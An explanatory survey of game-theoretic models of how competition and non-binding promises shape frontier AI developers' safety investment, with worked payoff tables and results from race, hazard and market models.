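# How competition and the difficulty of binding promises shape AI developers' safety choices

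## The choices developers face, and the ideas needed to study them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before it releases a model, it has to decide how much work to put into making the model hard to misuse and unlikely to cause harm on its own. Laws settle part of this, but much of it remains the company's decision, and two pressures affect that decision. One is competitive pressure, which is the gain a developer expects from moving faster than its rivals or the loss it expects from moving slower. The other comes from the company's freedom to change its mind after promising to be careful.

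Both pressures were visible in 2026. In February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, which had applied whatever its rivals did. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A little game theory helps explain why a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not slow down itself.

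### Four decisions and their price

A developer divides its computing power and staff between safety work and everything else. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of future systems. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI broke the promise. A developer also decides how long to test a model before release, and which behaviours to train in or forbid, including whether the model flatters its users (which researchers call sycophancy) or refuses to help with a weapon. It can also delay a model's release or decide never to release it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, counts testing, delay and a willingness to abandon projects among the requirements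 of responsible development.

Outsiders can check some of these decisions more easily than others. A release date is public. Anyone with access can count the weeks of testing, but not measure how hard the testers looked. A company could meet a pledge to devote computing power to safety partly by changing what it labels as safety work.

Each of the four involves a safety tax, which is the capability, speed or revenue that a developer gives up to make a model safer. In examples from Askell and colleagues, a speed limit lowers a self-driving car's performance, and a developer that refuses to build a certain facial recognition system loses the sale. The largest part of the tax is often time, because the money and people that go into safety could have been used to release the product sooner. Delay hurts a developer most where being first brings patents, customers who find it hard to switch, or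 priority access to scarce chips and talent.

Being first is not always an advantage, though. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite business research in which late movers often do better. They say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Customers may also offset part of the tax by paying more for a product they trust. This offset is probably small for now, since few buyers can judge how safe a neural network is.

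### Two payoff tables

Whether the tax is worth bearing depends on what the rival does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes this dependence exact with a small model. Two countries are racing to build AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks, though the same arithmetic applies to two companies. Each player chooses either a careful pace or a fast one that skimps on safety. Exactly one finishes first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to win. If only one goes fast, the careful player wins with probability x, less than one half. If either goes fast, both lose c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

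Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. Two careful developers then expect 6 each, the average of 10 and 2. If only one cuts safety, it expects 8 − c, where 8 is three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 2, and the careful one expects 4 − c. With c at 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the developer's own first and its rival's second.

**Prisoner's dilemma (shared cost 1)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival cuts safety |
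|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer cuts safety | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If its rival shows restraint, a developer gets a payoff of 7 by cutting safety and 6 by showing restraint too. If the rival cuts safety, the developer gets 5 by cutting and 3 by showing restraint. Cutting is better in both cases, so both developers cut and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both showed restraint.

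Now raise c to 3 and leave everything else alone.

**Assurance game (shared cost 3)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Developer cuts safety | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Restraint now pays better against a rival that restrains, 6 to 5. Cutting still pays better against a rival that cuts, 3 to 1. Each developer prefers restraint provided it can count on the other. (Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a rabbit alone.)

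A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both developers cut. A developer that switches to restraint alone lowers its payoff from 5 to 3. The assurance game has two, one where both restrain and one where both cut. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that equilibria matter because if everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one party would do better by departing from it, making the forecast wrong. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used Nash equilibrium to work out how much safety racing teams would choose.

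When a game has two equilibria, players can get stuck in the worse one. In Myerson's version of the stag hunt, each player gets 20 if both are aggressive and 50 if both are friendly, but a player who turns friendly alone drops from 20 to zero. Staying aggressive is therefore reasonable for a player who expects the other to do the same. To switch, they need a shared reason to expect friendliness from each other, and one player can't create that by acting alone.

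The tables also show an externality, a harm or benefit to others that a party ignores when making a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that cuts safety alone moves from 6 to 7 while its rival falls from 6 to 3. Two of the rival's three lost points are expected winnings that shift to the first developer. The third is the rival's loss from catastrophe risk, which the first developer created and does not count. The table leaves out the public. If any cut in safety also harmed the public by 20 points, the developers' payoffs, and so their choices, would stay the same. Askell and colleagues expect many harms from AI to fall on third parties, such as defendants whom biased risk-scoring software misjudges, and point out that a large enough disaster could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. They think other industries mostly avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation,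 liability and customers have pushed the costs of such harms back onto the producer.

### Why it matters which game is on

In the assurance game, trust can be enough to make restraint the better choice. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 6p + 1(1 − p) and cutting has one of 5p + 3(1 − p), so restraint is better when p exceeds two thirds. Inspections or shared test results could raise p above that threshold without anyone paying a fine. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint would be better only if p exceeded 2, which is impossible, so a developer would cut even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

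Somebody therefore has to change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of slightly more than 1 for cutting safety turns the game into an assurance game, or stag hunt, and a fine of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some solutions to a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. This favours penalties when it is unclear which game developers face, if governments can design them well.

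Abraham and colleagues show that the players are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, which marks the border between the games. The left side is the extra winnings a player expects from going fast against a careful rival, and it equals 2 with the numbers above. This gain is smaller when the gap between first and second place is smaller or when skimping gives less of a head start.

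Writers disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and most of them are writing about states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both refrain and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the one left behind gets 0. They then argue that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone and that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. In their revised table, racing alone pays 3 and mutual racing pays 1, so racing no longer beats restraint when the rival refrains; the two pay the same. They warn that little should be read into the numbers beyond their order. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar view of a race to superintelligence and call it a trust dilemma.

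The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building AI alone with mutual restraint, using q for the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss when control fails, building alone has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD, and mutual restraint has a value of zero. Restraint is therefore better when q exceeds W/(W + D). Someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good would prefer mutual restraint if they put q above 10%.

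These arguments all depend on the size of the shared risk, which nobody has measured and rivals may not agree on. Suppose one developer puts c at 3 and its rival puts it at 1. The rival will cut safety whatever the cautious developer does. The cautious developer expects this and cuts safety too, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both players perceive the same risks, but it may be the closest to the actual industry. A company can also be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

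### Promises that fall due later

Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma could try to escape it by agreeing to restrain themselves, but each would then gain a point by breaking the agreement. This is an example of a commitment problem, in which someone benefits from making a promise now but will want to break it when the time comes to keep it. A single company can face a commitment problem even without an agreement with a competitor.

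Suppose a developer promises to pause its next model if the safeguards are not ready. The model is finished before the safeguards are. Pausing would lose the developer 5 units of value through lower sales and a weaker competitive position, while breaking the promise would lose it 2 through bad press and a few resignations. The developer therefore releases the model. It would keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 5, so other penalties would have to add more than 3 to the reputational damage. If breaches are discovered only half the time, the total penalty for a discovered breach has to exceed 10.

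The developer itself may want that penalty. Suppose it gains 3 from being believed at date 1, because good people join and lawmakers hold off, and there is a 40% chance the safeguards won't be ready. If it keeps the promise, it loses 2 on average (40% of the 5 it loses by pausing), which leaves a net gain of 1. But anyone who knows how much it would lose by pausing and by breaking the promise can foresee the breach, so nobody believes the promise and the developer doesn't gain the 3. With a penalty above 5, people believe the promise, and the developer never incurs the penalty because it keeps its word. The developer would do even better if people believed a promise that didn't bind it, since it would gain 3 minus 40% of the 2 it loses by breaking the promise, or 2.2, so outsiders have good reason to be wary of promises that a developer would lose little by breaking.

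A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect to be kept because breaking it costs more than keeping it. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he observed that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which helps them because nobody would lend to a company without it. He also saw that staking one's reputation on a promise works only if others can observe what happened, so a bargain may have to specify something visible that only approximates what the parties care about. For example, a developer could promise a certain number of days of testing rather than "adequate care", which is harder to observe. Visible loopholes also weaken a commitment, which is a reason to closely examine escape clauses, the terms in a safety policy that let a developer relax it.

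Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can arise without bad faith or short-sightedness. In their example, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will build no dams there. People build anyway, because they foresee that protecting the houses will be sensible once they exist. The government then builds the dams. The best plan at date 1 includes a term for how expected policy affects what people do now. By date 2 they have already acted, so the term drops out and a different policy is best. A developer is in the same position at date 2, when staff have already joined and lawmakers have already held off.

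Competition changes how much a developer loses by keeping its promise. If rivals pause too, the developer may lose 1 instead of 5 by pausing, and the reputational penalty of 2 is enough to make it keep the promise. This is the argument for a conditional commitment, which applies only if rivals do something comparable. If a rival is catching up, the loss may rise to 8 by the time the developer has to pause, and a penalty of 6 that looked sufficient when it made the promise is no longer enough.

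Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules so that self-interested parties choose what the rule-maker wants. A fine for cutting safety is a crude example. Rules are harder to design when only one side has the relevant information. A developer knows better than any regulator how ready its safeguards are, so fining companies that release before their safeguards are ready also gives them a reason to claim readiness.

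### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can show what follows from its assumptions, for instance that a larger shared loss turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but not that real developers face those payoffs. Experiments record what people or language models do in a game, usually for small stakes and always with payoffs the experimenter chose. Those payoffs determine whether the players face a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round poses none, because each player gets 2 if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, where two safe players expect 59 each and two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so safety is better for the pair once the risk exceeds about 13%. Training experiments can establish that a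 given reward causes a given disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, though perhaps only in models smaller than the ones companies sell. Studies of other industries involve real money and real accidents, but whether their findings apply to AI is doubtful. Case records can settle what a company promised and what it did, but rarely why, since a rushed release can have many causes. Audits judge many companies by the same standard but depend heavily on what the companies disclose, and surveys record what people are willing to say they believe. The text of a law or an agreement shows what a developer must do, but only its enforcement shows whether a developer that breaks it ends up worse off than one that complies.

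## Formal models of why rivals cut safety effort

The payoff tables for two developers allow only two choices, a careful pace and a fast one. Real developers can cut testing a week at a time, and how much they cut may depend on how many rivals they have and what they know about those rivals. Armstrong and colleagues built the first formal model to include all of this, circulating it in 2013 and publishing it in a journal in 2016.

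### A race that the highest score wins

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival wins and its AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team builds a working AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

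The maximum capability, μ, determines how often dropping precautions changes the winner. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10. If they range only up to 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats a completely safe one.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows any capability, even its own. (Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build.) If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.0067s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff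 by 0.005. At s = 1 the gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts safety. The two balance at s = 0.75, the Nash equilibrium. There, the chance of disaster is 25% and each team expects a payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, it chooses safety level s = x/2 in this example. Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise, while strong teams can take some care and still have a good chance of winning. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

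When developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and its rival 1.0. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by dropping its own to just under 0.3. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, where the rival would have to give up all precautions just to tie. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Larger leads allow more safety, and the average chance of disaster over all possible leads is 52%.

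The formulas in the model give the following chances of disaster, all with μ = 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Information raises it because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a clear reason to cut safety, while a team without that knowledge can't tell whether cutting safety would help it.

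At lower enmity, however, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own (bottom row). More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

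### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, which is rarely true of research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but adds luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology. Each state's chance of winning depends on its lead, after subtracting safety, multiplied by a number m called decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 77% of the time when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model becomes the earlier one.

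Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because developers gain little from cutting safety if doing so probably won't change who wins. In simulations with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. In less decisive races, two states that know they are close no longer need to compete for a small remaining advantage, so they quickly become more careful. A state that knows only that it is weak keeps taking risks for longer. If AI progress still depends largely on luck in finding ideas that work, developers may make the race safer by disclosing their capabilities, but disclosure may be harmful near the end of the race.

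Two Cold War examples illustrate how information about a rival's progress could calm a race or speed it up. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force came to believe the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Verified figures might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly proved that a rival was close, and the US government sped up its satellite programme in response. These cases don't test the mechanism, because nobody can measure how decisive either race was.

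Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because several developers train and deploy powerful models at the same time. When the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own. If enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its capability, making the two states' precautions equally important can halve the level of safety they choose.

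### Racing towards a prize with negative value

These models take the number of racers as given and don't address whether the race is worth entering. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases both the share spent on speed and the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

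In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, Dziuda explained why a profit-seeking firm would do this: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that leaves the race still suffers if there is a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs everyone 20, and the race ends in catastrophe 40% of the time whoever is in it. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, which is −2. A firm with an even chance of winning expects −5 if it joins and −8 if it stays out, so it joins.

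*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a starker version of this argument, in which making the catastrophe larger deters nobody. The loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. This result requires the danger to be about the same no matter who deploys or when. If a firm could make everyone safer by waiting, the size of the catastrophe would affect when it deploys.

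The critical number of firms also affects what governments should do about computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also raise the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is above the critical number, but lower it when the number is below, because firms spend some of the resources on safety. Restricting chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think the model may also explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to give up safety to keep pace.

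### What a month of delay has to be worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits this pressure into parts and quantifies each. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research for the whole period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so slowing down takes a drastic cut in capabilities research. Halving its share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

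The model represents danger as a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of disaster. The hazard is higher when models are more capable and when capability is rising quickly, and safety knowledge lowers it. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. But delay also means more months with dangerous models in use. The value of a month, V, is the net fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If V is 1%, the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01, which raises a developer's expected payoff by about 1% because the developer collects it only if no catastrophe happens. V can therefore be compared directly with the money that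 a month of delay costs.

Consider three developers moving at the same pace, and ask when each would accept one more month.

A common rule, which binds all competing developers at once, delays everyone by a month without changing anyone's chance of winning. The industry loses only r, the discount for receiving its profits a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. It should accept the delay as long as V is at least r.

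Next, suppose each developer chooses for itself, but a lottery awards the commercial prize, so speed earns nothing. A developer that waits alone still loses r, but it lowers the total hazard by only V/N because the other developers don't slow down. It therefore accepts the delay when V/N is at least r, or V is at least Nr. With three developers, that threshold is 0.75%. The extra 0.5 percentage points come from the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. One developer's month of delay makes all three safer by V/3 each, but that developer counts only its own V/3.

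In the final case, speed improves the odds of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. If three developers are level, each wins with probability one third. One that waits a month alone lowers its chance by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. In the baseline, the prize is worth 3B, where B is the value each surviving developer has whether or not it wins. A developer therefore expects B plus a third of 3B, or 2B. The lower chance of winning reduces this by 0.05B, or 2.5%. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75%, and the developer gets only V/3 from waiting, so V must be at least 8.25%. In general, the developer accepts the month only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half.

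V is lower at slower paces in the baseline, so developers slow down until it has fallen to their hurdle and then stop. This is where they end up:

| | V needed to accept another month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
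| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Under the common rule, the developers do almost no capability research and rely on the growth of computing power for progress. An industry seems unlikely to agree to this. If the rule is allowed to add at most 12 months, the best version gives a 30-month takeoff period with a 47% chance of catastrophe. The rule in the table maximises only the developers' joint payoff. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour going even slower, and what customers lose by waiting for better models, which would favour going faster.

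### More rivals, open publication and restraint by one developer

Adding developers raises the hurdle, to 5.0% with two, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues spread a fixed pool of resources over more firms, whereas each developer in Gan's model brings its own computing power. Gan's model also keeps the industry's hazard at any given pace the same regardless of the number of developers. If each newcomer instead adds a hazard of its own, developers may devote less computing power to research as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one developer to five in every case calculated.

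Open publication removes both the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from one shared frontier and nobody can get ahead. A developer that does more research then brings forward everyone's arrival, including its own, by only a third as much as if all three had done so, and it adds only a third as much to the shared hazard. These two factors of a third cancel, so the condition is V = r, as under the common rule.

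This result need not contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable a rival is without becoming more capable themselves, whereas sharing findings closes the capability gap between them. Real releases would fall well short of this ideal because any lag gives the publisher a head start, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't account for people who might use published findings to do harm.

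Restraint by a single developer achieves far less than a common rule. The first column below is the research share one developer adopts while its two rivals respond as they like.

| Restrained developer's share | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same share bound everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case the lone developer achieves between 27% and 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Its rivals slow down only a little from 50%. This limits a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down too and can leave every firm better off.

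When one developer holds back, its rivals may not slow down at all. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But with three or more developers, each month of speed also raises a rival's chance of winning by more than it did before, which is a reason to go faster. For small amounts of restraint, the reason for caution is stronger when the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of developers. With three developers the threshold is 3B, exactly the baseline prize, so a small slowdown by one developer leaves the others' speed unchanged. With four developers the threshold is 8B, and rivals would speed up if the prize were smaller.

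Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a similar weakness. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would be about 4% with the same safety spending and a common rule on research shares. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it yields a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe falls to 66%, instead of the 63% it would reach at an unchanged pace. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits with no limit on speed, and concludes that it could lower risk but wouldn't slow the race.

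### Where the numbers come from

None of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario. Gan also assumed that developers spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so it is not a prediction of the model. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 points in the racing hurdle because that is what remained after discounting and the hazard externality. If real developers race for other reasons, such as prestige or a belief that they are more careful than their rivals, this method would attribute the effects of those reasons to the prize as well.

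The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If developers instead start by counting all the hazard their speed creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it does acts as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

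If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, a racing developer's hurdle is 1.7% and the contest accounts for 69% or 20% of a much smaller gap. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ would make developers choose the 50% share. The model also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. Without that progress, a month of delay only adds exposure to dangerous models, and neither racing developers nor an industry under a common rule would want to slow down. The developers also set their pace once and never revise it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up.

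### When competition pays for safety

In the models described so far, no developer gains customers by being safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which firms can attract customers this way. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

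Here competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, but some of those sales come from its rivals and are no gain to the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, a cut in costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to an agency acting alone as to an industry acting together, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With three agencies and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.67. At that ratio, if doubling the safety data halves the part of accident costs that more training can remove, the agencies end up with about 29% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit.

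More competition doesn't always bring more safety. With more agencies, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training, so the level of safety that agencies would fund themselves falls. The provider invests more when it has more agencies as customers, and with enough agencies this outweighs the fall. Spending more than is best for the industry may still be too little for the public, because industry profit counts harm to the agencies' customers only where it costs the agencies something.

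The provider is in a worse position because its safety training helps every agency, but it gets back only the part of the benefit that it can bargain for in fees. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power, and the benefit of its safety data to the agencies is proportional to the square root of the amount of data. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider chooses a quarter of the safety level that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together pay more for a safer model, but they have no way to do so because they negotiate separately. A legal minimum for the provider's safety level can help, and it never lowers the total amount of safety training. Unlike Gan's developers, nobody in this model can respond to the minimum by speeding up, although a provider facing very strict rules might leave the market.

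### Why the models disagree

In both Gan's and Tsoy's models, competitors put more than is best for the industry into whatever takes business from their rivals, which is speed in Gan's model and safety in Tsoy's. If Gan's customers gave the prize to the developer with the best safety record, the contest would reward caution. If one agency's accident made customers distrust every booking chatbot equally, Tsoy's agencies would gain no advantage over each other from safety and would ignore part of the benefit their safety brought to rivals, much like developers facing a shared hazard.

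It therefore matters a great deal who suffers from an accident and whether customers can trace it to one company. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The model also assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of the market, whereas the race models assume a large reward for coming first. The models differ, too, on whether safety takes time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety is subtracted from a team's score, while in Tsoy's, a travel agency can buy more safety data without falling behind.

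The same company could fit both descriptions. A developer might spend heavily to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or inventing refund policies, because business clients notice and can switch, yet still move too fast on hazards it shares with everyone. But a frontier developer is the provider in Tsoy's market, not one of the travel agencies, so it may spend too little on safety even where clients notice failures. Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, so it includes no race between providers.

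## Formal models of when rivals can restrain each other

Real developers watch each other and adjust their pace, unlike the developers in Gan's racing model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If they meant what they said, Hassabis and Amodei described an assurance game, in which each player prefers to pause if the others do. The question is when players in such a game can reach the better outcome on their own.

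### Two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh give their fullest answer in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard stays level or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

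Suppose the firms are level with each other and on the threshold. They could pace, which means moving at speed g and staying on the threshold forever. If they both race instead, each gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they accept the hazard. Because the hazard can change as they pull away from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing together is better for the firms than pacing together, so they wouldn't pace even if they fully trusted each other.

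If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows down still gives up 1 − g of its own progress, but without getting a slower rival in return. Its profit growth falls by the full (1 − g)α, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. The main theorem follows from these two comparisons and covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions.

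| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The width of the middle region is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If it didn't hurt at all, the two cutoffs would coincide and the firms would have nothing to coordinate.

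Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current rate of profit. If the firms are tied on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. The case itself starts with one firm slightly ahead. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, the follower has 0.10, and the leader earns about 35% more. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

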